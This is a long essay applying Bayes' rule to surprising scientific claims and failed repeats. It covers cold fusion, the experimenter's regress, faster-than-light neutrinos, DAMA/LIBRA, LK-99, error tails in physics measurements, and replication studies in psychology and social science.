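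| Hit rate (r) | Each negative multiplies the odds by | Each positive multiplies the odds by | 10 positives in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 40 | 10⁴⁶ to 1 against |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 25 | 2 trillion to 1 against |
| 0.15 | 0.87 | 7.5 | 1,500 to 1 for |
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 2.5 | 580 to 1 for |
| 0.02 | 1 | 1 | neutral |

With a hit rate of 0.8, a single failure cuts the odds to a fifth. With a hit rate of 0.05, a failure barely changes the odds, but a success only multiplies them by 2.5. At 0.02, the effect would appear no more often than false reports do, so no record of successes and failures could distinguish it from error. A claimant who dismisses failures because the hit rate is low therefore can't treat a success as proof.

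The record in the last column rules out a robust effect but is fairly good evidence for a fickle one. Claimants therefore have an incentive to choose the hit rate after seeing the results, which overstates the evidence for the claim. The value that fits this record best is 0.10, which gives about 4,600 to 1 in favour of the effect. Someone with no idea of the hit rate in advance could give every value from 0 to 1 equal weight and average over them. The record would then favour the effect by about 340 to 1 if e is 0.02, but count against it by about 13 to 1 if e is 0.10. Not knowing r weakens the case for the effect, but in this example not knowing e matters much more.

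Believers argue more convincingly that sceptics who allow for shared errors among positive results must also allow for shared shortcomings among negative ones. Suppose that twenty groups buy palladium from the same supplier and all of them find nothing. With r = 0.15 and e = 0.02, twenty independent failures would divide the odds that the effect is real by about 17. But if there is a 50% chance that the effect could not occur in that supplier's metal at all, the twenty failures only about halve the odds.

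Worledge, who reviewed the field for the Electric Power Research Institute, an American body that supported work on cold fusion, thought both sides had excuses of about equal quality. Supporters could explain a failed repeat by saying that traces of contaminants might have kept deuterium out of the palladium, or that neutrons might come in bursts of a few minutes that hour-long counts would miss. Sceptics could just as easily attribute the neutrons to background radiation and the tritium to a contaminated spot in the metal. He called the explanations for failure "at best" plausible rationalisations, and wanted people to look closely at a large fraction of the data instead.

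A claimant who blames failed repeats on an unknown condition can strengthen the claim by identifying that condition. According to Messinger and colleagues, the Italian physicist Francesco Scaramuzzi told an audience in Rome in 1993 that American and Japanese groups had found such a condition. Excess heat never appeared in cells with fewer than 0.85 deuterium atoms per palladium atom, he said, and nearly always appeared above that ratio. This is a much better claim than "sometimes it works" because it implies that r is close to 1 above the threshold, so even one carefully measured cell above it that produces no excess heat is strong evidence against the claim. Experimenters have to measure the ratio before they look at the heat, though, because otherwise it is tempting to find a reason to distrust the ratio in whichever cells didn't work.

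### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks the difficulty goes beyond missing instructions. Experiments depend on skills that people cannot fully write down, so people usually judge whether an experiment was done properly by whether it gave the right result. When they disagree about what the right result is, they cannot use this test, and the argument over whose experiment was competent can go on indefinitely. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (Franklin 1999), which argues against the view, summarises it as the claim that a correct outcome is one that a good apparatus gives, and a good apparatus is one that gives the correct outcome.

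Collins developed the idea by comparing two cases. In one, a scientist named Harrison had great trouble building a working copy of a type of laser, even though he had experience with such lasers and good contacts among experts. Nobody concluded that the laser was impossible, because everyone already knew that it could work. They could also tell when one was working, because it could vaporise concrete.

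The other case was gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland reported detecting about seven signals a day in large aluminium bars, far more than astronomers thought possible. Six other groups built detectors and found nothing. *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's summary of Collins's account, notes that Weber criticised all six experiments and that his critics found fault with five of them. When Collins asked physicists how they decided whom to believe, they mentioned things like the experimenter's reputation, the size of the laboratory and nationality. In Collins's view, a forceful campaign by one physicist, whom he later identified as Richard Garwin, ended the dispute.

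Allan Franklin, who with Howson had given the Bayesian account of why experimenters' checks work, replied that physicists can escape the circle by calibrating their detectors with a known, or surrogate, signal. Some of Weber's critics did this with electrostatic pulses and eventually persuaded Weber to do the same. These tests indicated that Weber's bars were no more sensitive than the critics' detectors. The critics also had other reasons for doubt. According to the magazine Nautilus, one was that simultaneous signals had been found in data recorded four hours apart, which was an accidental test of how often the method reports false signals. By 1975 physicists agreed that Weber had not established the claim.

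Collins answered that calibration works only if people accept that the surrogate signal resembles the real one. One researcher objected that a pulse applied to one end of a bar is not equivalent to a wave passing through the whole of it, and Weber could have held out longer by making the same objection. Collins also says Franklin misread his argument, which did not claim that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. Franklin argues in *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the laser case does not support the regress, because everyone could see when the laser worked, and that the gravitational-wave case is not typical of physics. By 2016 Franklin and Collins were writing a paper together, *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement*, in which they still disagreed about method and about the motives of the people involved, but no longer about whether social factors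 play any part in the acceptance of results.

In Bayesian terms, the regress is a problem of estimating r for a particular laboratory. Franklin is right that calibration offers a way out, because it gives an estimate that does not depend on the disputed result. Collins is right that the estimate depends on an assumption, but anyone who rejects the assumption has to explain why the original apparatus would respond so differently from the others to the real signal when it responds to the surrogate in much the same way. I find the regress more troubling for cold fusion than for Weber's waves. Any gravitational wave that reached Maryland would have reached the other detectors too, so their builders only had to show that the detectors could sense it. A cold fusion experiment has to produce the effect as well as measure it. An electric heater can show that a calorimeter would have registered the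 heat, but there is no surrogate that shows whether the palladium was in a condition to produce any.

About half a dozen further claims to have detected gravitational waves came to nothing before September 2015, when much larger instruments recorded a signal that physicists soon accepted. The teams had practised on fake signals that a few colleagues secretly inserted into the data, which directly tested their hit rate. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2018) recalls at first taking the 2015 signal for another false alarm, but being convinced within three days. Collins writes that from then on people could judge the competence of such experiments by their outcomes, as with the laser.

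### How a failure divides the blame

A failed repeat counts against a combination of things, which are the claimed effect and the assumption that this attempt met the conditions for it. Philosophers call the second an auxiliary hypothesis. In a 2001 paper, the philosopher Michael Strevens worked out how Bayes' rule distributes the blame. Let h be the probability of the main hypothesis and a the probability of the auxiliary, and suppose that the two are independent and that the failure rules out their both being true. The new probability of the main hypothesis is then

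*h × (1 − a) ÷ (1 − h × a)*

and the new probability of the auxiliary is the same expression with h and a exchanged.

If a claimed effect has a 50% chance of being real, and an attempt to repeat it had a 90% chance of meeting the right conditions, a failure lowers the probability of the effect to about 9% but the probability that the attempt was sound only to 82%. The result is different when a student fails to get the textbook result in a physics class. If the textbook law has a probability of 99.99% and the student had a 90% chance of setting up the experiment properly, the failure lowers the probability of the law only to 99.9%, but it lowers the probability that the student set up the experiment properly to below 0.1%. So it is reasonable to blame the student in the classroom and the claim in the research laboratory, although the two failures look alike.

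If the effect always appears under the right conditions and the experiment never gives a false report, this is the rule for a negative result with a in place of r. A claimant who says that outsiders rarely meet the conditions lowers a, which does protect the claim. But it would be inconsistent to assume without evidence that the claimant's own attempts met them. The claimant may have good evidence, such as years of experience with the metal, and others could test it by having the claimant run the experiment in their laboratory.

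The formula allows for blaming the auxiliary. Gershman (2019), drawing on Strevens, gives Neptune as an example of how such explanations can lead to discoveries. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and blamed the assumption that they knew all the planets. This was the right bet because Newton's theory had an enormous record of success. More importantly, they could look for an unseen planet, and they found it where the calculations put it. An unknown impurity in palladium is a comparable explanation only once somebody identifies the impurity, adds it, and gets heat.

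### Results that nobody publishes

All these calculations depend on the number of attempts, which the published record may not show. A laboratory that finds nothing has little reason to write it up. One of Garwin's colleagues told Collins that an ordinary paper saying they had looked and found nothing would have "just sunk without trace". In the earlier example of 100 laboratories, with r = 0.15 and e = 0.10, the full record counted 3 to 1 against the effect. If only 10 of the 90 failures had been published, a reader would see ten successes in twenty attempts and calculate odds of 33 to 1 in its favour. Even with a false-report rate of 0.02, 500 attempts to detect an effect that does not exist would produce about ten positive reports.

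Publication bias can also favour negative results. In the first months after the Utah announcement, negative results had a ready audience. Messinger and colleagues quote the Caltech physicist David Goodstein, who wrote in 1994 that refereed journals almost never published cold fusion papers. From then on, the missing results were presumably mostly positive, along with failures by believers, who had no more reason than anyone else to advertise them. Unpublished successes are weak evidence, however, because nobody can estimate how often rumours of them are false. At a workshop in October 1989, Nathan Lewis complained of hearsay about confirmations from laboratories that had not presented their work at meetings or in journals.

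The absence of a result can sometimes be evidence too. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) analyses cases in which weak evidence for a hypothesis should make people less confident of it, because stronger evidence would have been easy to get. Suppose that an effect has only one weak experiment in its favour, with a Bayes factor of 3, and that a decisive experiment is cheap. Suppose also that the chance of someone having reported a decisive success by now is 80% if the effect is real and 2% if it isn't. The absence of any such report multiplies the odds by about 0.2. Combined with the weak experiment, it lowers the odds that the effect is real by about 40%.

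This argument assumes that somebody would have done the better experiment. When ambitious scientists avoid the subject, the 80% figure is much too high. If it were 10%, the missing report would multiply the odds by about 0.92, so the weak experiment would keep almost all of its weight.

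## How often surprising measurements in physics have been wrong

The worked examples so far used false-report rates of 2% or 10% for convenience, but the history of physics can supply better numbers. Physicists have measured many quantities repeatedly, publishing an error bar each time, usually the range that should contain the true value about 68% of the time. If the error bars are right, two measurements of the same quantity should rarely be far apart relative to them. The share of pairs that are far apart therefore gives a rough estimate of m, the chance of an undetected mistake.

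### Comparing 41,000 measurements

*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) collects 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from particle physics, nuclear physics, medical trials and interlaboratory studies. In an interlaboratory study, many laboratories measure the same thing, such as the age of an archaeological sample, without knowing one another's answers. Bailey used only quantities with at least five independent measurements and did not try to remove results that were later corrected or retracted, since they were the best available when they were published.

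Bailey then compared every measurement of a quantity with every other one, dividing the difference between each pair of values by their combined uncertainty, which is the square root of the sum of the squared error bars. If one laboratory reports 80 ± 3 and another 100 ± 4, the difference is 20 and the combined uncertainty is 5, so the two disagree by four sigma. If errors followed the normal distribution, or bell curve, about one pair in 1.7 million would disagree by more than five sigma. The table shows Bailey's results, with a small extra set of fundamental constants such as the speed of light.

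| Kind of measurement | More than 2 sigma | More than 3 sigma | More than 5 sigma | More than 10 sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% | practically never |
| Medical trials | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Interlaboratory studies | 35% | 23% | 12% | 4.2% |

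Disagreements of more than five sigma are about 40,000 times as common in particle physics as the normal distribution predicts, and about 200,000 times as common in interlaboratory studies. The typical error bar is still about the right size, but a small minority of measurements are very wrong.

Bailey describes some of these errors. In 1996 Germany's national metrology institute published a value for Newton's gravitational constant that was 50 sigma from the accepted one, and it took eight years to trace the error to a plausible but false assumption about one electrical component. Several nuclear half-lives measured by the US standards laboratory disagreed with everyone else's because a ring that held the samples in position had been slipping slowly for 35 years. In one comparison, a laboratory reported a radioactivity of 139,352 for a water sample whose true value was about 31. Bailey thinks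 the long tails arise because researchers make few truly independent checks.

A pair can disagree because either measurement is wrong, so the table does not give m directly. Bailey also estimated how individual measurements spread around the right value, and those estimates imply that about 2% of measurements in particle physics and medicine, and about 10% in interlaboratory studies, are off by more than five of their own error bars. Only about half of these errors would be in the direction of any particular anomaly, so the 2% in the earlier examples was reasonable for ordinary physics, and perhaps a little high.

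A larger discrepancy is stronger evidence of a real effect, but not by as much as a normal distribution would imply. Under that distribution, a ten-sigma result is about 10¹⁶ times rarer than a five-sigma one. In Bailey's data, ten-sigma disagreements are only about six times rarer than five-sigma ones in particle physics, and three times rarer in interlaboratory studies.

Great care does make large errors much rarer. When the six most experienced national laboratories compared physical standards such as mass and length, Bailey found that perhaps one result in 1,000 was off by more than five sigma. The same six did no better than other laboratories at chemical analyses, such as measuring the mercury in salmon. Laboratories that share methods can also agree on a wrong answer, so Bailey regards all these figures as lower bounds.

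### Error bars that were too small

Others had found the same overconfidence in smaller sets of data. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) looked at how physicists' values for constants changed over time. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) describes the "surprise index", the share of new results more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old one. The index should be 2%, but it was between about 10% and 40%.

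Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, compared the earliest and latest measurements of 340 quantities in particle and nuclear physics. The later measurement had to be at least four times as precise, so that it could be treated as the true value. Between 15% and 30% of the old values were off by more than two sigma, compared with the 5% a normal distribution predicts. About 5% were off by more than four sigma, roughly 700 times the prediction, even though Shlyakhter excluded errors above ten sigma to remove gross mistakes.

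The problem persists in recent measurements. Bailey found that leaving out results from before 2000 did not shorten the tails for most kinds of data. *Hubble tensions* (2022), which examines 163 published values of the expansion rate of the universe, also lists outliers from after 2000, even though astronomers had become much more careful about systematic error by then.

Measurements can also agree too well. Between 1935 and 1941 several teams measured the speed of light and got values between 299,771 and 299,776 kilometres per second. In 1942 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended 299,776, with an uncertainty of 4. The true value is about 299,792, four of Birge's error bars away. Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, recounts how Birge later reviewed eight of the results, which six investigators had obtained by four methods. They agreed twice as well as their error bars implied. Birge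 thought that an investigator whose first results were far from the accepted value would search for errors until the result came close to it, then stop searching.

If Birge was right, published anomalies should be more reliable than other results, because someone who gets an unexpected answer keeps looking for a mistake, and referees look too. Bailey makes this point and thinks this scrutiny hides some outliers. But an author who hopes for the unexpected answer may stop checking as soon as it appears, and even a determined search misses some mistakes.

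### Why particle physicists ask for five sigma

Particle physicists learned that chance can produce convincing bumps in their graphs. In 1968 Arthur Rosenfeld estimated how often their searches could produce false bumps and advised theorists to wait for nearly five sigma. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, argues that the five-sigma rule began mainly as a crude correction for looking in so many places, and that many physicists who now apply it don't know this.

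Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, argues that the usual reasons for requiring five sigma are also reasons not to use one threshold for everything. A search that could find a signal at any of a thousand energies has far more chances of a false alarm than an experiment that measures a single number. Some results are much more surprising than others, and physicists already allow for this informally, using what Lyons calls a "subconscious Bayes' factor". Finally, systematic errors are hard to estimate. If they dominate and the team has underestimated them by a factor of two, a five-sigma result is really a 2.5-sigma one, which chance produces about 20,000 times as often.

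Lyons suggested different thresholds for different claims, as a basis for discussion rather than as rules. He proposed three sigma for the production of single top quarks, which the accepted theory predicted at a known mass, and five for the Higgs boson. He proposed seven for supersymmetric particles, which could appear in many places, and more than eight for neutrinos travelling faster than light.

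Lyons also gives an example in which two results have nearly the same significance, but one favours an effect and the other counts against it. Suppose an experiment should record one event if the effect does not exist and ten if it does. It records ten, a 5.2-sigma result that strongly favours the effect. If the experiment runs ten times as long, it should record 10 events without the effect and 100 with it. Suppose it records 31. This is a 5.3-sigma departure from no effect, but the Bayes factor is about 120 million to one against the effect. Neither hypothesis predicts 31 events, so anyone who got that result would do well to look for a fault in the experiment.

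According to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020), five sigma is useful because it rules out chance as a plausible explanation, so physicists can concentrate on systematic effects. In December 2015 two detectors at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, showed a modest excess of photon pairs at an energy of about 750 GeV. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers on what it might be, but by the following August the excess had disappeared as more data came in. Waiting for five sigma would have avoided that episode, but it would not have helped with the three claims that follow.

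### Neutrinos faster than light

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced that neutrinos, nearly massless particles that pass easily through rock, had travelled the 730 kilometres from CERN to its detector at Gran Sasso in central Italy faster than light. They seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds early on a journey of 2.4 milliseconds. The team had recorded more than 15,000 neutrino events, calculated a significance of six sigma, and spent months searching for a mistake before asking other physicists to help find one.

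There was already evidence against OPERA's result. In 1987 neutrinos from an exploding star reached Earth within hours of its light, after a journey of about 168,000 years. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before the light. However, they had much lower energies than OPERA's neutrinos.

Some critics suspected that the error came from the long pulses of protons CERN used to make the neutrinos, since nobody could tell when in a pulse a given neutrino had started out. The team repeated the experiment that autumn with very short pulses and got almost the same answer. This ruled out pulse length as the source of the error, but the repeat used the same clocks and cables.

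In February 2012 OPERA reported two possible faults in its timing, one in an oscillator and one in the connection of an optical fibre that carried the GPS time signal to the detector. Physics Today's *CERN issues statement about OPERA neutrino result* (2012) explains that the two would have changed the measured flight time in opposite directions. The loose fibre turned out to be the cause, having delayed the signal by enough to account for the 60-nanosecond discrepancy. ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso, timed seven neutrinos from the same beam and found that they travelled at the speed of light, within the measurement error. In June, according to an update to CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2011), four Gran Sasso experiments, including OPERA, reported the same.

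ICARUS's seven neutrinos were better evidence than OPERA's 15,000 because they did not depend on the bad connection. Even Lyons's eight-sigma threshold might not have stopped the claim. OPERA estimated its systematic error at about 7 nanoseconds, so with unlimited data a 60-nanosecond shift would have passed eight sigma. Bayes' rule would have been a better check. With an illustrative prior of one in a million and a 1% chance of an undetected fault, the probability that the claim was true could not have risen above about 1 in 10,000.

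### A dark-matter signal that nobody else sees

For more than twenty years, the DAMA/LIBRA collaboration, also at Gran Sasso, has reported a yearly cycle in faint flashes from sodium iodide crystals. Astronomers think that invisible dark matter surrounds our galaxy. As the Earth circles the Sun, its speed through this matter should rise and fall over the year, and so should the rate at which dark-matter particles hit a detector. The collaboration puts the significance of its combined data at 13.7 sigma, which is far too high for the cycle to be a chance fluctuation.

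Many detectors made of other materials have found nothing, but for years DAMA/LIBRA's defenders could answer that dark matter might interact differently with sodium or iodine. Two groups therefore built detectors of sodium iodide, the material DAMA/LIBRA uses. COSINE-100 started in South Korea in 2016, and ANAIS-112, with 112.5 kilograms of crystal, started in Spain in 2017. *Combined Annual Modulation Dark Matter Search with COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112* (Carlin, Cho and colleagues, 2025) combined six years of data from each. DAMA/LIBRA's annual cycle has an amplitude of about 0.010 counts per day per kilogram per kiloelectronvolt. The combined data gave 0.0005 ± 0.0019 in the wider of two energy ranges and 0.0027 ± 0.0021 in the narrower, excluding the DAMA/LIBRA signal at 4.68 and 3.53 sigma respectively. According to *Dark Matter Searches with Sodium Iodide Detectors* (2026), ANAIS-112 stopped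 taking data in January 2026, with enough to reach a sensitivity of about five sigma on its own.

The DAMA/LIBRA team attributes the disagreement to others' assumptions about dark matter, or to subtle differences in how much light the crystals give off. In *DAMA/LIBRA dark matter signal*, Heikinheimo, Sassi and colleagues (2026) allowed for many such possibilities at once, including unusual interactions and different light yields. They still could not reconcile the signal with the null results from LZ, PICO-60 and CDMSlite, which use other detector materials.

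The failed repeats of DAMA/LIBRA are strong evidence against it because dark matter, like a gravitational wave, would pass through every laboratory, so a sufficiently sensitive detector should usually find it. But nobody has found the fault in DAMA/LIBRA, so an error can last for decades in a careful experiment. In 2022 the COSINE-100 team showed that a method of subtracting background similar to DAMA/LIBRA's can create a yearly cycle in data that has none, though the cycle peaked at the wrong time of year.

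### A superconductor tested within weeks

On 22 July 2023 a group in Seoul posted two papers claiming that LK-99, a compound of lead, phosphorus, oxygen and a little copper, was a superconductor at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to at least 127 °C. Superconductors carry current without resistance, and all known ones need to be far below freezing to do so at ordinary pressure. The group's evidence included a sharp fall in resistance near 105 °C and a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet.

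The recipe needed only common ingredients and a furnace, and laboratories around the world were trying it within days. By mid-August they had explained both observations. A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences found that copper sulphide, an impurity the recipe leaves behind, changes its crystal structure near 104 °C, and its resistance drops sharply. Researchers at Peking University showed that ordinary magnetism could make flakes of the material tilt up on a magnet. A Max Planck institute in Stuttgart grew pure crystals without the sulphur and found that they were insulators.

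These explanations weakened the claim far more than failed replications alone would have. Supporters of a result can blame a failed replication on poor samples, as some did at first with LK-99. That is harder when the impurity has the same transition at the same temperature and the purest samples show no sign of the effect.

### Anomalies that held up

LK-99 attracted so much attention partly because superconductivity had surprised physicists before. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller at IBM's laboratory near Zurich reported signs of it in a copper oxide at around 30 kelvin, or −243 °C. The record had been 23 kelvin since 1973, and oxides seemed unpromising because most are insulators. Their paper, cautiously titled "Possible high Tc superconductivity in the Ba-La-Cu-O system", came out in September, and groups in Tokyo and Houston had confirmed the result by the end of the year. Early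 in 1987 Paul Chu, Maw-Kuen Wu and colleagues reached 93 kelvin with a related compound, and Bednorz and Müller won the Nobel Prize that October.

Quasicrystals took longer to be accepted. In April 1982 Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist working at the US National Bureau of Standards, fired electrons at a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese and saw sharp spots in a pattern with tenfold symmetry. Crystallographers believed this was impossible, because no regularly repeating arrangement of atoms can produce such a pattern. Colleagues were sceptical, and Shechtman did not publish until November 1984. Other laboratories reproduced the pattern within months. The chemist Linus Pauling accepted the observation but argued that it came from several ordinary crystals grown together. From 1987 onwards, larger samples allowed more precise X-ray tests, which persuaded most crystallographers.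 Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in 2011.

True anomalies are not always confirmed as quickly as in these examples. From 1968, Raymond Davis's detector, a huge tank of cleaning fluid in a South Dakota gold mine, caught only about a third of the neutrinos that theory predicted from the Sun. Davis had to extract a handful of argon atoms from hundreds of tonnes of liquid, so an experimental error seemed likely. No other experiment checked the result until a Japanese detector also found too few neutrinos in 1989. Around 2001, a Canadian experiment showed that most of the neutrinos change on the way to Earth into types that Davis's detector could not register.

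How quickly others confirm an anomaly depends largely on how hard it is to test. Anyone with a furnace could make a copper oxide or LK-99, but detectors that could check the results from Davis's tank or DAMA/LIBRA's crystals took years to build. Three years without confirmation therefore counts heavily against an anomaly if the experiment takes a week, and much less if it takes a decade.

### Which past cases to count

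We can't estimate the chance that a new anomaly is real from the four cases here that failed and the three that held up, because they were chosen for being instructive. Collections of vindicated outsiders have the same problem. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, the philosopher Huw Price (2022) defends open-mindedness about cold fusion, and in 2011 he bet a dinner on a cold fusion device against OPERA's neutrinos. But he accepts that history has "far more examples of fringe proposals that were not vindicated by later developments".

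Nobody has a complete list of the surprising measurements that turned out to be wrong. Textbooks record the successes and a few spectacular mistakes. Most false anomalies probably disappear when someone in the laboratory finds the fault, and others never get into a journal. Bailey notes that six-sigma claims of faster-than-light neutrinos and of evidence for cosmic inflation had disappeared by the time the papers were published. A list of failures could also include some real effects that physicists gave up on too soon.

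Even a complete list of reported anomalies would show only what share of them were true. That share is a posterior probability, like the newspaper's record in Richard Price's example, so it depends on the prior as well as on the false-report rate, e. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten reported anomalies held up and that the hit rate was 80%. Then e would be about seven times the prior odds, or 0.7% if one in 1,000 of the effects people looked for was real and 7% if one in 100 was. Bailey's kind of record is more useful for estimating e because it covers ordinary measurements, whether or not anyone found them surprising.

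Bailey's figures still leave a wide range for e. If e is 0.1%, as in the best comparisons of physical standards, a single report can have a Bayes factor of up to 1,000. If e is 10%, about the rate of large errors of either sign in interlaboratory studies, the limit is 10. For a new kind of experiment on a difficult material, e is probably closer to 10%, since Bailey expects measurements at the frontier to have the longest tails. Good calibration can bring it closer to 0.1%.

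Bailey's record also covers only quantities that at least five groups measured, so it omits anomalies that one laboratory reported and nobody else pursued. It is a poor guide to fraud, because most of the data come from reviews that would have dropped results withdrawn for misconduct. Physicists have never systematically repeated a random sample of their surprising results, though researchers in psychology and biomedicine have begun to do this with theirs.

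## How often published findings survive a repeat

The best-known attempt to check a large set of published results came from psychology. The Open Science Collaboration, a large network of volunteers, took 100 studies from 2008 issues of three leading journals and tried to repeat the main result of the last experiment in each article. The teams asked the original researchers for their materials and had them review the plan beforehand (*Examining reproducibility in psychology*). In the results, published in 2015, about 36% of 97 findings reached statistical significance again, and the effects were on average half as large as in the original studies (Macrì-Demartino, Egidi and colleagues, 2024, *Mixture priors for replication studies*).

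Of two other projects, one had a higher success rate and the other a similar one. In 2018 the Social Sciences Replication Project repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, with much larger samples than the originals, and 13 of them (62%) gave a significant effect in the same direction. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which finished in 2021, planned to repeat 193 laboratory experiments from 53 papers but completed only 50, from 23 papers. About 40% of the results it tested held up. None of the 193 experiments was published in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat it without asking the authors, so Messinger and colleagues' complaint about the Utah paper would apply to a good deal of biology too.

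The largest set of replication results so far came out in April 2026. SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, drew 3,900 papers at random from social and behavioural science journals of 2009 to 2018. Researchers repeated 274 claims from 164 of the papers, with samples that typically had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that 49% of the papers replicated, meaning that the repeat gave a significant result with the same pattern. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. In another 10% of papers, the repeat gave a significant result with the opposite pattern. Chance would produce such a reversal only about 2.5% of the time if there were no effect, so differences in the people, the methods or the execution probably explain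 some of them.

The figure of 49% depends on what counts as success. The SCORE team applied thirteen measures to the same repeats and got success rates from 29% to 75%. The highest came from pooling each repeat with its original, which counts the original result as evidence for itself. Measures of whether the two effects were about the same size gave some of the lowest. The sample was also less random than it looks. Researchers started repeats of 198 of the 1,500 eligible papers, chosen partly by cost and by who was available.

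The share of findings that are true can differ from the replication rate. Suppose a repeat detects a true effect 90% of the time and wrongly confirms a false one, in the same direction as the original, 2.5% of the time. A replication rate of 49% then implies that about 53% of the original findings were true. But if true effects are much smaller than the originals suggested, the repeats may detect them only 60% of the time, and the same replication rate implies that about 81% were true. The SCORE team adds that an original study and its repeat can share a faulty measure or a confounding factor, so a finding can replicate perfectly and still be misinterpreted.

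### Ioannidis's formula

Ten years before the psychology results, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis had argued that low success rates were to be expected. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, worked out what share of positive findings in a field should be true. The calculation starts from R, the number of true relationships divided by the number of false ones among all those that researchers test. A study detects a true relationship with probability 1 − β, its statistical power, and reports a false one by chance with probability α, usually 5%. The odds that a positive finding is true are then

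*R × (1 − β) ÷ α*

Pauker (2005) pointed out in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research* that this is Bayes' rule in odds form. R is the prior odds, and the rest is r ÷ e if chance is the only source of false reports.

Ioannidis then added a bias term, u. It is the proportion of analyses that should have come out negative but end up as positive findings anyway, because of flexible analysis, selective reporting or poor design. Bias turns some misses into hits and many more true negatives into false reports, so the odds become

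*R × (1 − β + uβ) ÷ (α + u − uα)*

The table gives the resulting Bayes factors for a study with 80% power and an α of 5%, and for an ideal study in which chance plays no part. The figures are illustrative.

| Bias (u) | Bayes factor, ordinary study | Bayes factor, no chance error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | unlimited |
| 1% | 13 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.7 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 3.3 |

The right-hand column is 1 ÷ u, the same ceiling that an undetected error places on a physics experiment.

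Ioannidis gives the example of a search through 100,000 gene variants, of which perhaps ten affect the risk of schizophrenia, so the prior odds (R) are 1 in 10,000. With 60% power, a result that just reaches significance multiplies the odds by 12, which still leaves the variant only about a 0.12% chance of being a real cause. A bias of 10% cuts the multiplier to 4.4. Genetics findings from those years fit this fairly well. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of 600 reported links between genes and common diseases. Of the 166 studied at least three times, only six had replicated consistently.

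In the same example, suppose that ten unbiased teams test one variant and a reader hears only that at least one of them found something. This multiplies the odds that the effect is real by just 2.5, because ten tests of a variant with no effect have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. (Ioannidis prints a lower figure for this case, but the paper's formula gives 2.5.) If the reader learns that exactly one team succeeded and nine failed, the odds fall by a factor of about 200.

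Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that false claims were more common than many people suspected, but called Ioannidis's argument partly circular. They wrote that a bias term of even 10% weakens every study so much that only research with a prior of 50% or more can come out as probably true. They also objected that he treated all significant results alike, so that a p-value of 0.001 counted for no more than one of 0.05. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the equations work with any threshold, and that a finding can be more likely true than false only if bias is below the prior odds.

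Ioannidis is right about the ceiling, but Goodman and Greenland make the stronger case that it proves nothing about the literature, because his conclusion depends on the values of u he assumed for each kind of study. They are also right to worry about combinations of studies, since the low ceiling applies to a combination only if the studies share the same bias.

### Two ways to score a repeat

Counting a repeat as a success or a failure throws away information. A repeat that just misses significance and one that finds no effect both count as failures, though they are very different evidence. Statisticians have proposed Bayes factors that distinguish the two.

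Verhagen and Wagenmakers (2014), in *Bayesian tests to quantify the result of a replication attempt*, compare a sceptic's and a proponent's predictions for the repeat. The sceptic predicts no effect, while the proponent predicts an effect like the original one, with the uncertainty that the original data leave. The replication Bayes factor is the probability of the repeat's data under the proponent's prediction divided by their probability under the sceptic's. Ly, Etz and colleagues (2018), in *Replication Bayes factors from evidence updating*, show that it equals the ordinary Bayes factor for all the data together divided by the one for the original data alone.

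In one study, 28 people tried golf putts, and those told that their ball was "lucky" sank 65% of them, against 48% for the rest. The difference was statistically significant, but its Bayes factor was only 1.8. A repeat with 124 people found a difference of two percentage points, which brought the combined Bayes factor down to 0.32. The replication Bayes factor is 0.32 ÷ 1.8, so the repeat counts nearly 6 to 1 against the effect. In another study, apes watched a person who had a false belief about where an object was, and 20 of 30 looked first at the place where the person would expect it. The Bayes factor was 1.15, which is practically no evidence. In a second experiment, 17 of 22 did so. Taken alone, with every possible success rate given equal weight, that result has a Bayes factor of about 7. Measured against the prediction from the first experiment, it has a Bayes factor of 16, because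 that prediction was more precise and proved correct.

Pawel and Held (2021), in *The sceptical Bayes factor for the assessment of replication success*, ask whether the repeat would convince a doubter. They run Bayes' rule backwards from the original result. For a chosen level, say 10, they define a sceptic who expects any effect to be so close to zero that the original data favour the sceptic's view over no effect by only 10 to 1. They then compare this sceptic's view with that of an advocate who takes the original result at face value. The repeat succeeds at level 10 if its data favour the advocate's view over the sceptic's by at least 10 to 1. The sceptical Bayes factor is the highest level at which the repeat succeeds.

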